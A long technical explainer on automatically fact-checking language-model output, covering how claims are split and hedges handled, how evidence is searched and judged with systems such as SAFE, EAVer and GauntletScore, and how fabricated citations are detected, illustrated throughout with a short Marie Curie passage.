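FActScore (Min et al., 2023) established the practice of splitting machine-written text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information. It reports the share of these facts that the evidence supports. Its test texts were biographies, where most sentences contain something to check. Exhaustive splitting works less well on general chatbot answers. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, SAFE, whose splitting prompt extends FActScore's, extracted claims from 93.5% of the sentences that annotators had marked as containing none.

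VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, using a single prompt that either lists those in a sentence or states that there are none. Each claim keeps modifiers such as dates and places. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared this prompt with FActScore's, using the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, for both. FActScore's prompt produced an average of 22.92 claims per text and VeriScore's 8.33. VeriScore's prompt led to better final verdicts, scoring 69.8 against 65.5 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts.

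Extracting too many claims can hurt accuracy because of how systems combine the verdicts. For single sentences and short passages, Magomere and colleagues counted a text as supported only if every claim in it was supported. FActScore's prompt produced about 11 claims per sentence, and VeriScore's produced between 2 and 3. If a checker correctly accepts 97% of true claims and makes its mistakes independently, it will accept a true sentence with 3 claims 91% of the time, but one with 11 claims only 72% of the time.

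Magomere and colleagues also trained their own extractor, which identifies causes, comparisons, negations, attributions and other relationships in a sentence before splitting it. This helps keep those relationships intact. In "She probably died of an illness caused by radiation", for example, the causal link is the main thing to check. The trained extractor produced 8.14 claims per text and scored 71.75. Its training rewarded both well-formed claims and correct final verdicts, so the relationship step accounts for only part of the gain.

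### How claim size changes the score

Factual precision, the share of checked claims that are supported, depends on how an extractor divides the text into claims. The Curie passage has one error however it is divided, but its score can range from 75% to 92% depending on the number of claims.

| How the passage is divided | Claims | Supported | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four whole sentences, with the opinion removed | 4 | 3 | 75% |
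| The two Nobel Prizes separated | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Birthplace and birth year separated as well | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| The Nobel sentence split into eight claims instead of two | 12 | 11 | 92% |

An extractor can easily get eight claims from the Nobel sentence: that Curie won a prize, a Nobel Prize, the Nobel Prize in Physics, a Nobel Prize in 1903, the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, and the corresponding claims about chemistry. All are true, but after the first few they add no information. Splitting can also lower a score if the extractor produces several versions of the Kraków error.

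Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but it also implies that at least one state has a ban and that California exists. They therefore leave claim size out of their evaluation. A workable rule is to separate two details only if one could be wrong while the other is right, and to stop once the pieces repeat each other. Scores for two texts are comparable only if the same extractor, with the same prompt, produced both sets of claims.

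### Controlling granularity and context

Huang's *DecMetrics* scores a set of extracted claims in three ways. Completeness is a small language model's estimate of the probability that the claims together support the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the original text supports. Semantic entropy measures how varied the claims are. A program puts claims in the same group if one implies the other, then calculates −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of claims in each group.

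The six Curie claims are independent of one another, so each forms its own group and the entropy is ln 6, or about 1.79. When the Nobel sentence is split into eight claims, they all imply that Curie won a prize, so they fall into one group. The entropy drops to about 1.10, although the total number of claims has doubled. Entropy is therefore a useful guard against padding, but it isn't enough on its own. In Huang's tests, the small model Llama 3.2 3B had by far the highest entropy, at 2.62, because it produced many different claims, but the source text supported only 11% of them.

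Huang used the three scores as rewards to train a small extractor, and about 99% of its claims were faithful to the source text. But on a benchmark of short claims that came with evidence, all seven checkers scored 0.1 to 6.6 percentage points higher with the original claims than with the extractor's smaller ones. Splitting the claims with GPT-4 helped three of the checkers, hurt three and made no difference to one. Huang blames the rule that every piece of a claim must be supported, since some pieces are unimportant and hard to verify.

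*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes a system designed to keep context while still using small units. It stores a simple claim as a triple of subject, relation and object, and attaches details such as time and place as qualifiers. The claim about the physics prize would become (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) with the qualifier "time: 1903". The triple and the qualifier each count as one unit in the score, so a text that gave the wrong year would lose credit for the qualifier but keep it for the triple.

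Liu and colleagues tested the system on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, in which people had already marked each atomic fact as supported or not. With their main model, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 8.2 percentage points, against 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker, a system that uses triples without qualifiers. When they scored each triple and its qualifiers as a single claim, the gap grew to 9.2 points. TriQua's advantage is small, and the test may favour it, because the human scores also came from very small units. On more varied texts, the source supported 98.5% of TriQua's claims, 97.0% of VeriScore's and 92.9% of RefChecker's. VeriScore's claims were more often self-contained, though.

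For short claims with the evidence already supplied, Liu and colleagues got their best results by checking each claim whole instead of splitting it. This scored 86.2 on F1, slightly ahead of TriQua's 85.9, and the lead grew to 4.1 points with a smaller model. Huang's result agrees. Neither test involved searching for evidence, and a small, specific claim might make a better search query.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps sentences whole unless their structure is complex. The system draws a graph for each sentence, with the entities as points and a line between any two that the sentence connects. If the graph is in one piece and no two entities are more than three steps apart, the system checks the whole sentence at once. Otherwise it checks each connection separately, then searches for more evidence on any part that remains unsettled. In the Curie passage, the birth sentence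 links Curie to Kraków and to 1867, so its entities are at most two steps apart. In the Nobel sentence, if each year is attached to its prize, 1903 and 1911 are four steps apart, connected through both prizes and Curie, so the system would check the parts.

Wang and colleagues ran the systems on answers averaging 465 words. ElementCheck checked about 18 sentences per answer, while VeriScore checked 34 claims and SAFE 94. ElementCheck and VeriScore were about equally good at separating supported sentences from the rest on 2,468 sentences that both covered, with balanced accuracies of 73.8% and 74.4%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each type of verdict, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. When the systems also had to distinguish refuted sentences from those with too little evidence, ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%.

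The graph seems to contribute little. In one test, Wang and colleagues sent the same share of sentences for separate checking each time but varied how they chose them. Balanced accuracy was 66.1% when they chose by graph, and between 65.1% and 65.7% when they chose by sentence length, by number of entities or at random. Most of the benefit must come from keeping sentences whole and from the second search.

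Whole sentences are a good unit for checking a long document with little effort. They are less suitable for comparing tone with truth, because one sentence can contain both a hedged claim and an unhedged one, or both a true claim and a false one.

### What to do with hedges

The extractor can mishandle a hedged sentence by discarding it as speculation or by keeping it without the hedge. If "probably died of" becomes "died of", the checker tests a stronger claim than the text made.

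Claimify's selection prompt lists "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" among the sentences with nothing to verify. That is reasonable for a vague prediction, but a model following the same instructions might also discard "She probably died of an illness caused by radiation", which a biography could confirm or refute. If an extractor regularly drops hedged claims, hardly any will remain to compare with the confident ones.

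Other prompts tell the model to preserve the wording. TriQua's instructions keep words such as "can" and "may" inside the relation, which would give (Marie Curie, probably died of, an illness caused by radiation). The prompt in *CREDENCE* (2026) requires each claim to keep the same reporting verb and the same modality (words such as "may" that express possibility or necessity). It also forbids turning a reported intention into an event that happened. Its automatic check looks only for 27 reporting verbs, such as "claimed" and "suggested", so it would not detect a missing "probably". ElementCheck avoids the problem by giving the checker the full sentence.

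If an extracted claim keeps its hedge, the checker has to know what would refute the hedged claim, and this depends on how strong the hedge is.

| Wording | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| "She died of an illness caused by radiation" | Establishes radiation as the cause | Establishes another cause |
| "She probably died of an illness caused by radiation" | Makes radiation the likeliest cause | Makes another cause more likely |
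| "She may have died of an illness caused by radiation" | Shows that radiation is a plausible cause | Rules radiation out |

A claim with "may" is so hard to refute that rating it "supported" is little evidence that the text is accurate. Predictions are even harder to check. If a forecaster says it will probably rain and the day stays dry, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, and only a long series of forecasts can show whether "probably" was justified.

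The best solution is to store the claim without its marker and keep the marker and the original sentence beside it. The fourth sentence of the Curie passage becomes "Marie Curie died of an illness caused by radiation", with "probably" in a separate field. The checker tests the unhedged claim first. If the evidence supports that claim, it also supports the hedged version. If not, the checker tests the hedged version too. With only the Nobel article as evidence, the hedged version would pass, but the unhedged one might not.

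The verdict on the hedged claim shows whether what the text said was correct, so it counts toward the text's factual precision. The verdict on the unhedged claim shows whether the statement qualified by "probably" was true, so it is the one used to compare tone with truth.

Strengtheners should also be removed from the claim and recorded. Removing "undoubtedly" from the sentence about the professorship barely changes what a checker has to look for, but a record of the word is needed to calculate the overconfidence rate, the share of claims with strengtheners that are false. Words that change the content of a claim, such as "around" in "born around 1867", should stay in it.

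### The Curie passage as six claims

| Number | Self-contained claim | Marker | Source sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marie Curie was born in Kraków. | None | First |
| 2 | Marie Curie was born in 1867. | None | First |
| 3 | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | None | Second |
| 4 | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. | None | Second |
| 5 | Marie Curie was the first woman to become a professor at the University of Paris. | "undoubtedly" | Third |
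| 6 | Marie Curie died of an illness caused by radiation. | "probably" | Fourth |

The birth year is a separate claim, but each prize year stays with its prize. "Born in 1867" is complete because a person has only one birth year, while "won a Nobel Prize in 1911" leaves out which prize Curie won. Separating the birthplace from the birth year also confines the error to claim 1.

Claim 5 should stay whole. An extractor could split it into "Marie Curie was a woman" and "Marie Curie was a professor at the University of Paris", and both would be true even if another woman had been appointed before her. Claim 6 could be split into the claim that she died of an illness and the claim that radiation caused it, with "probably" applying only to the second.

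### What to check first

A long text can contain more claims than anyone has time to check. In Wang and colleagues' tests, VeriScore extracted about 72 claims per 1,000 words, so a 10,000-word report would contain around 700.

Researchers have ranked claims by public interest, by the harm they could do if false, and by relevance to a topic. Metropolitansky and Larson consider such rankings subjective, and Claimify doesn't rank claims. Someone with a particular use in mind can still sensibly choose which claims to check first. A travel writer planning a visit to Curie's birthplace should start with claim 1, and the editor of an article on radiation safety should start with claim 6.

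A checker should start with the claims that would do the most damage if wrong, including any that the rest of the argument depends on. Among claims of similar importance, those that are easy to get wrong should come first, such as exact figures, quotations and statements that someone was the first or only person to do something. The checker should also look early at any claim for which the model gives a different answer when asked again. Tone shouldn't set the order, since it would put the Kraków error behind the correct claim about Curie's death.

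An estimate of a text's overall accuracy should be based on claims drawn at random from the full list. The riskiest claims are likely to contain more errors than the rest, so a score based on them would make the text look less accurate than it is. The same reader can check the riskiest claims too, as long as the score counts only the random sample.

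## Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

A checker writes a search query for a claim, retrieves some passages and decides whether they support the claim, refute it or leave it unsettled. If the claim is still unsettled, the checker can try another query or return "not enough evidence". Each step can fail separately. In most of the tests below, finding the right passage was harder than reading it.

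### The loop applied to the Kraków claim

The first claim from the Curie passage is "Marie Curie was born in Kraków". It can be checked with the query "Marie Curie place of birth", which doesn't name a city. If the query were the claim itself, a search engine would favour pages that contain both "Marie Curie" and "Kraków", including any that repeat the mistake. If the first query fails, a second can use her birth name, Maria Skłodowska, because Polish records from before her marriage wouldn't call her Curie.

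The verdict depends on what comes back. The table lists four passages that a search could plausibly return.

| Passage | Verdict on the Kraków claim | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A Nobel Prize page that gives Warsaw as her birthplace | Refuted | Confirm with a second, independent source |
| A page about her two prizes, with no birthplace | Not enough evidence | Search again |
| A memoir of her schooldays in Warsaw | Not enough evidence, since families move | Search again |
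| An unsigned web page that gives Kraków | Supported, by a weak source | Look for better sources |

The Nobel page refutes the claim without mentioning Kraków, so the checker has to know that a person has only one birthplace and that Warsaw and Kraków are different cities. A checker that stopped at the unsigned page would confirm the error. Another chatbot might even have written that page.

The loop should end quickly for this claim, since the Nobel site and the biographies all give Warsaw. The checker should save with the verdict the query, the passage, its source and the date of the search, so that others can retrace the decision.

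### Five searches per claim, or one for several

SAFE, from 2024, checks long answers claim by claim. A language model rewords each claim so that it makes sense on its own and decides whether it is relevant. It then writes and runs up to five Google searches before giving a verdict. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count up to 13 calls for one claim, eight to the language model and five to Google. The six Curie claims could therefore take 30 searches, many of which would return the same few biographies.

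Later checkers search less. FIRE, by Zhuohan Xie and colleagues (2025), stops searching as soon as the model judges that it can decide the claim. VeriFastScore, by Rishanth Rajendhran and colleagues (2025), searches for evidence sentence by sentence, and then a single trained model extracts and labels the claims in one pass.

Zheng and colleagues' system, EAVer, groups claims about the same subject and rates its confidence in each one as high, medium or low. If every claim in a group is rated high, it gives verdicts without searching. Otherwise, it searches for evidence on the whole group, writes a short summary of the results and uses that summary to check every claim in the group. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work this way using 1,447 example checks written by a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.8.

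They compared the checkers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of 6,954 human-labeled claims that Wan and colleagues released in 2025 with their own checker, FaStFact. The macro-F1 scores in the table below measure agreement with those labels, and the search counts are averages over this benchmark and a second one.

| Checker | What it searches for | When it stops | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
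|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Each claim | After up to five searches | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| FIRE | Each claim | When the model can decide | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore | Each sentence | Before claim extraction | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | Each group with a doubtful claim | Usually after one search | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

EAVer's reduction in searches is too large to be an accident of the test, but its lead in accuracy is less certain. Zheng and colleagues ran the rival systems themselves and scored a verdict only if the extracted claim's wording roughly matched a claim in the benchmark. FIRE's claims matched poorly, with an extraction score of 32 out of 100 against EAVer's 74, so the two systems' macro-F1 scores cover partly different claims. On the second benchmark, SAFE and FIRE have almost identical scores on all three measures, which is odd for methods that search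 so differently.

Surprisingly, GPT-4.1 scored higher when it labelled claims from memory, without searching (70.7), than SAFE or FIRE did running on the same model. The mismatch in claims may explain some of the difference, but the result gives no reason to think that more searching always improves verdicts.

### Searching only when in doubt

EAVer avoids many searches by using a confidence rule, with no measurable loss of accuracy in Zheng and colleagues' tests. When they removed the rule, searches on FaStFact-Bench rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per answer and macro-F1 fell slightly, from 74.1 to 72.2.

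The shortcut fails, though, when the checker is confident but wrong, because it won't look the claim up. On the second benchmark, about 15% of EAVer's verdicts on high-confidence claims were wrong. Some of those claims did get a search, because they shared a group with a doubtful one, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors a search would have caught.

Confidence also poorly predicted which claims were hardest to check. Verdicts were right for 80% of low-confidence claims and 67% of medium-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that obscure names and technical terms produce precise queries, while familiar subjects produce broad ones. Their example is the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a search returns pages with both years, and the checker can easily pick the wrong one.

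The training may make this problem worse. Claude Opus 4.8 had the correct labels when it wrote the example checks, and was instructed to use them in setting the confidence ratings. It could therefore use the label to mark a plausible falsehood as doubtful, but the small model has to make the same judgement without one.

All six Curie claims would probably fall into one group. If the model rated its confidence in all six as high, it would never search, and only its memory could catch the Kraków error. If it doubted only the professorship, it would search for the whole group, but a query about the University of Paris might return nothing about her birthplace. The Kraków claim would then have been included in a search that found no evidence about it.

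The most extreme shortcut is to have a chatbot check a text without searching for evidence. Zheng and colleagues gave several models a question and an answer, and had them extract and label the claims from memory.

| Model, without search | Unsupported claims accepted, FaStFact-Bench | Unsupported claims accepted, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5% | 74.2% |
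| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.1% | 68.8% |

After training, and with search available, Qwen3-8B accepted 35.9% and 41.6% of the claims labeled "unsupported" in the benchmarks. Some of these claims may have been true, because the label includes claims that the evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted. Even so, a chatbot's approval of a text is weak evidence that the text is accurate.

An evaluator can easily estimate how many errors the checker misses in a given job when it passes claims without searching. The evaluator searches for evidence on a random sample of those claims, and the share of verdicts that change estimates the share that the checker wrongly passed.

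### Signals that need no sources

One way to screen claims without evidence is to have the model write the same answer several times and see which claims recur. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared many versions of this idea on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each model wrote an original answer and ten more to each prompt. The prompts called for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 subjects in science and geography.

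One of the simplest versions did about as well as any. It extracts claims from the original answer only. A small language model then estimates, for each claim and each of the other answers, the probability that the answer entails the claim. The claim's confidence score is the average:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m

Here m is the number of extra answers, and p₁ is the probability that the first of them entails the claim. If nine of ten new Curie biographies clearly gave Kraków as her birthplace and one gave Warsaw, the Kraków claim would score about 0.9. If only four did, it would score about 0.4.

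With the best scoring method for each model, a correct claim outscored an incorrect one 73 to 80% of the time on the biographies and 67 to 72% on the other subjects. Guessing would give 50%. Graphs of which claims appear in which answers performed almost identically but needed far more computation. Turning each claim into a question and comparing repeated answers to it worked badly. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", and she has several professions, so different answers can all be right. Using five extra answers worked nearly as well as using ten.

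Bouchard and colleagues also used the scores to edit text. When they dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. That is a large gain, but the filter removed more correct claims than errors. Of every 100 claims, about 72 were correct originally. About 45 of the 50 they kept were correct, so the filter removed about 27 correct claims and about 23 errors.

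Many of the lost claims were probably correct but rarely mentioned. If one biography in ten names the street where Curie lived, the street scores about 0.1, even if no other answer contradicts it. A score based on the absence of contradiction would rate such details higher, but it was worse at finding errors overall. The method also misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. In the case from the first section where nineteen of twenty answers give Kraków, the error gets a high score because it is repeated.

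A second model can catch some of these mistakes, since its training may have been different. The best evidence comes from a somewhat different task, in which the models have a document to read. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that gives each claim and its source document to two models from different providers. Both models found the claim supported with high confidence on 5,911 of 29,320 test claims, about a fifth. They were right on 98.7% of these, compared with the roughly 78% of all test claims that were supported, but 74 of the claims they accepted were still unsupported.

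Agreement between answers given from memory deserves less trust than that. Two models trained on much the same web pages can learn the same false birthplace, and comparing their answers won't expose it. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Both screens are best used to decide where to search first. They can't produce a verdict of "supported" because they don't involve any evidence.

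### When retrieved evidence makes things worse

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested the search for evidence separately from the reading of it. They gave the same models each claim alone, with passages from a keyword search, and with gold evidence, the passages chosen by the datasets' annotators. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024. The first figure in each cell is for the 8-billion-parameter version and the second is for the 70-billion-parameter version.

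| Dataset | Claims and evidence | Retrieved evidence instead of none | Gold evidence instead of retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Claims from fact-checking sites, web pages | +21.6, +6.8 | +16, +14 |
| SciFact | Expert-written biomedical claims, abstracts | +0.3, +0.3 | +19, +18 |
| ClimateFEVER | Climate claims, Wikipedia | +3.9, +20.1 | +20, +22 |
| ClimateCheck | Social media posts on climate, abstracts | −24.4, −19.4 | +14, +15 |

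Gold evidence added 14 to 22 points in every case. Replacing the 8B model with the 70B one while keeping the search results added 18 points on AVeriTeC, 6 on ClimateCheck and about 1 on each of the other two datasets. On three of the four, better passages helped more than a model almost nine times the size.

On ClimateCheck, retrieved evidence lowered the models' scores considerably. A post such as "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast" shares hardly any words with a scientific abstract, so a keyword search returns the wrong abstracts, and the model bases its verdict on them. Gold evidence may not have made up for the loss. Adding its gain of 14 or 15 points to the scores with retrieved evidence gives about 42% and 50%, below the 53% and 54% that the models got with no evidence. This estimate assumes that both comparisons used equally good search results, but the study used two slightly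 different keyword methods.

High accuracy on a dataset like ClimateCheck doesn't prove that a system has checked the claims. A simple statistical classifier that saw only the words of each claim reached 60% accuracy by learning which words go with which labels. The two top systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition, which do their own searching, scored 37% and 40%.

A stronger model didn't solve the problem. Usmanova and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 on two small samples.

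| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC, correct out of 63 | ClimateCheck, correct out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 38 |
| Retrieved once | 24 | 33 |
| Retrieved again if the model requested it | 30 | 31 |
| Gold | 55 | 39 |

Some of the drop from 51 to 24 may be correct behaviour. Under the prompt, the model had to judge how the evidence relates to the claim and answer "not enough information" if the evidence was insufficient. A model that receives irrelevant passages and follows this instruction will be marked wrong whenever the dataset's label is "supported" or "refuted". The 51 correct answers with no evidence may also overstate the model's ability, because AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks and the verdicts could well have been in the model's training data.

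Letting the model search again helped on one dataset but not the other. On AVeriTeC, it requested a second search for only 16 of the 63 claims and gave a verdict on the other 47 after one search. It got 33 verdicts wrong in all, so at least 17 of those 47 must have been wrong. The model was stopping too soon, a weakness that a confidence rule shares. A safer rule would require another search, with a new query, whenever no retrieved passage addresses the claim directly.

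A good source can be the wrong one for checking a biomedical claim. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, checked 1,752 health claims from five collections against PubMed, a database of biomedical research abstracts. Some claims were about research findings, and others came from public-health news and rumours.

| Input | Small biomedical classifiers | Language models giving only a label |
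|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 0.547 | 0.331 |
| Claim with PubMed abstracts | 0.386 | 0.343 |
| Claim with gold evidence | 0.692 | 0.648 |

These are average macro-F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1. PubMed abstracts made the classifiers much worse and barely helped the language models, although both improved greatly with gold evidence. For the language models, the effect of PubMed abstracts varied by collection. They raised the score from 0.118 to 0.502 on PubMedQA, whose questions are based on PubMed abstracts, and from 0.291 to 0.486 on SciFact, but lowered it from 0.257 to 0.224 on PUBHEALTH, the largest collection. Checking a rumour about a vaccine policy may require a news report or an official guideline, but a PubMed search will return reputable papers about vaccines instead.

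Deka and Singh also calculated how the models would have scored if they had used PubMed only for the collections where it helped. The classifiers would have scored 0.567 and the language models 0.381, both a little better than with the claim alone. Deka and Singh chose those collections using the test results, so a real system would probably gain less. Choosing a source to suit the claim is still sound practice. Biographies and university archives suit the Curie passage, and a medical database might help only with the claim about her death.

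### Refuted, or just not confirmed

Checkers often confuse "refuted" with "not enough evidence". ElementCheck, for instance, became much less accurate when it had to tell the two apart. Usmanova and colleagues examined a sample of 40 errors from four datasets, and about 30% of those from ClimateFEVER involved this distinction. That is only a handful of cases, and two language models classified the errors.

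The labels are part of the problem. Annotators differ on how much contradiction it takes to refute a claim, and their instructions often don't specify this. The ClimateFEVER guidelines don't specify whether evidence must imply a claim to support it or only be consistent with it. For 38% of the 40 errors, both language models rated the dataset's label as mistaken or debatable. Usmanova and colleagues therefore treat differences of less than about five points between systems as noise.

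The other difficulty is deciding what to conclude when a source doesn't mention a fact. The Nobel question-and-answer page omits Curie's professorship, but it isn't a full account of her career, so the omission doesn't count against the claim. But if her name were missing from a complete list of the university's professors, the claim would be refuted. A checker therefore has to judge whether a source would have included the fact if it were true, and a short retrieved passage rarely contains enough to tell.

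EAVer avoids the problem by using one label, "unsupported", for both. This is simpler, and it suits an editor who will cut anything unconfirmed. But if the search finds only the Nobel page, the true claim about the professorship gets the same label as the Kraków error. The error needs a correction, and the true claim needs another search. Merging the two would also count true statements as false when the verdicts are used to compare tone and truth.

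To return "refuted", a checker must quote the passage that conflicts with the claim and state in one sentence why both can't be true. For the claim "She was born in Kraków", that sentence is "She was born in Warsaw, and a person has only one birthplace." If the checker can't write such a sentence, it should return "not enough evidence".

### Checking against a supplied document

When a text is supposed to follow a particular document, there is no need to search for evidence. The usual example is a summary of a news article. LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for this task, has 29,320 human-labelled claims from eleven datasets and pairs each claim with the document to check it against. The score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets.

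The benchmark isolates the reading step by giving every system the same document, so a wrong verdict can't result from a bad query. Long articles with one altered detail make the reading hard. The benchmark doesn't test whether a system can choose between sources, notice that a page is out of date or recognise that it needs to search again. It also doesn't test whether a claim is true. If the supplied document said Curie was born in Kraków, the correct verdict on a claim that she was born there would be "supported".

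GauntletScore scored 79.5% on this benchmark, matching the best published system. It splits a claim into parts and asks more than one model a multiple-choice question about each part. A formula then combines the answers, starting from even odds and counting evidence against a claim only if two models agree on it. GauntletScore uses a third, more expensive model unless the first two both find the claim supported with high confidence. It can also search the web, but Hobbs and Hinson turned that off for the test.

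Both are founders of the company that sells GauntletScore. GauntletScore's code, prompts and choice of models are secret, but the founders published the verdict on every claim, so anyone can verify the score.

The full system may add little to a good single model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 80.0% and the third model alone scored 79.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. The full system accepted more of the supported claims (82.5% versus 79.7%) but caught fewer of the unsupported ones (77.5% versus 79.5%), so an editor would prefer it if avoiding false alarms mattered more than catching errors.

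Performance also varied widely between datasets. GauntletScore reached 90.6% on one that tests steps in a chain of reasoning, but 60.0% on answers to experts' questions. Guessing would score 50% on those answers, and the leading published systems scored between 59.0% and 60.6%. GauntletScore had the best published result on summaries of full-length news articles, at 76.5%, but it caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported claims, even though it had the right document to check them against.

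## Checking citations and quotations

A citation implies that the writer has read a source and that readers can check it, and some readers will trust the sentence more without opening the source. But a language model can produce a reference the way it produces any other text, by continuing a familiar pattern. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of AI errors in court cases, points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that legal citations all have the same format, so a model can easily generate fake ones by following the template.

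A reference adds support to a claim only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Are its details right, such as the title, authors and date?
3. Does it support the claim?
4. Is it a good source for that claim?

Suppose a chatbot adds a source to the third sentence of the Curie passage: "According to the Nobel Prize website's question-and-answer page *Marie Curie* (2008), she was undoubtedly the first woman to become a professor at the University of Paris." The page is real, and its title, publisher and year are correct, but it is about prizes and doesn't mention the professorship. The reference therefore doesn't support the claim, even though the claim is true.

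An editor should keep this claim and replace the reference. The PSL history page that dates her appointment would be better if it also states that she was the first woman in such a post. A checker should record separate verdicts for the claim and the citation, because a single verdict on the whole sentence would either reject a true claim or approve a useless reference.

### Does the source exist?

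The checker searches for the exact title in at least two databases that cover the field, such as PubMed for medicine, DBLP for computer science or a court's own records for rulings. If the reference includes a DOI (a permanent code that identifies a publication), the checker also enters it at doi.org and confirms that it leads to the cited work. In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) searched Medline, Google Scholar and the Directory of Open Access Journals for each of 115 references that ChatGPT-3.5 had written.

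Conferences have begun to automate this work. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, audited the 4,841 peer-reviewed papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and found fabricated citations in 53 of them. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well automated tools catch such citations.

Their benchmark has 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are correct. Nearly all the correct ones come from DBLP records of papers at five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The team made most of the faulty ones by altering real references, for example by substituting another paper's author list. Language models invented others, and 108 came from real incidents. The benchmark sorts the faults into 14 types and has six further labels for details such as whether the DOI works, the title exists and the authors match. These labels show which errors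 a tool misses. Most models caught invented conferences and placeholder authors, but nearly all had trouble with swapped authors and with titles that differed from a real one by a word or two.

The table gives results on the 1,119 references in the main public set. The last column shows what they imply for a batch with 2% faulty references, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

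| Tool | Faulty references flagged | Correct references flagged | Share of flags that are right, at 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

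At this rate, 20 in 1,000 references would be faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 18 of these, but it would also flag about 158 of the 980 correct ones. Someone would have to check every flag, since each is an accusation against a named author.

Database access increased GPT-5.1's false alarms because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match. Every database has gaps, and more than half of the correct references in this set have no DOI. A tool should therefore flag a reference only if several databases lack it or a record contradicts it, and should pass other doubtful cases to a person.

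The last two rows come close to that rule. Kim and colleagues' program, bibtex-updater, compares each reference with database records using fixed rules. In the final row, it sends Claude only the references it can't settle, and Claude can make further lookups. These two results are probably inflated, because the team developed the program alongside the benchmark and included correct references in it only after confirming them in databases. The language models' false-alarm rates are also unstable. On a sample of 150 references, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's rate from 58% to 21%.

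### Why a database record outranks a judge model

Kim and colleagues also asked three judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label 132 references as real or fabricated. The 80 fabricated references all came from real incidents. The majority verdict was right for 78 of them (0.975), but for only 17 of the 52 real papers (0.327).

The first figure means little without the second, because a judge that called everything fabricated would get all 80 right. But the 52 papers were unusually hard cases, which the benchmark had mislabelled as fabricated until an audit corrected the labels. The scoring also counted "uncertain" as "fabricated". Judges make fewer mistakes on ordinary references, as the table shows. The test still shows that a vote among three models would have repeated the benchmark's original mistakes, and that only records from outside the models could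 correct them.

A judge working from memory can assess only whether a reference looks familiar and plausible, so it may accept fabricated references, which are often plausible, and flag real papers that are new or obscure. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of the correct references from 2021 to 2023, but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Eleven models given real biomedical papers dated 2026 flagged between 95% and 100% of them. In 89% of these false alarms, the models gave the date as a reason, for instance that 2026 was "in the future".

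A matching record is direct evidence that the work exists, and anyone can open it, so it should settle the question even if a judge model's verdict differs. Adding the record to the model's prompt isn't enough. For references with swapped authors, bibtex-updater caught 98.5% on its own. GPT-5.1 caught only 47.8%, even with the program's findings in its prompt, because it often attributed the mismatches to database errors.

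### Are the details right?

The checker compares the reference's title, authors, date, journal or court, and page numbers with the publisher's record. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) describes a citation error by a lawyer for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Her team had used Claude to format a citation to a real academic journal, and Claude supplied a false title and false authors. Readers might still find such a source, but they would have to work out which article the lawyer meant.

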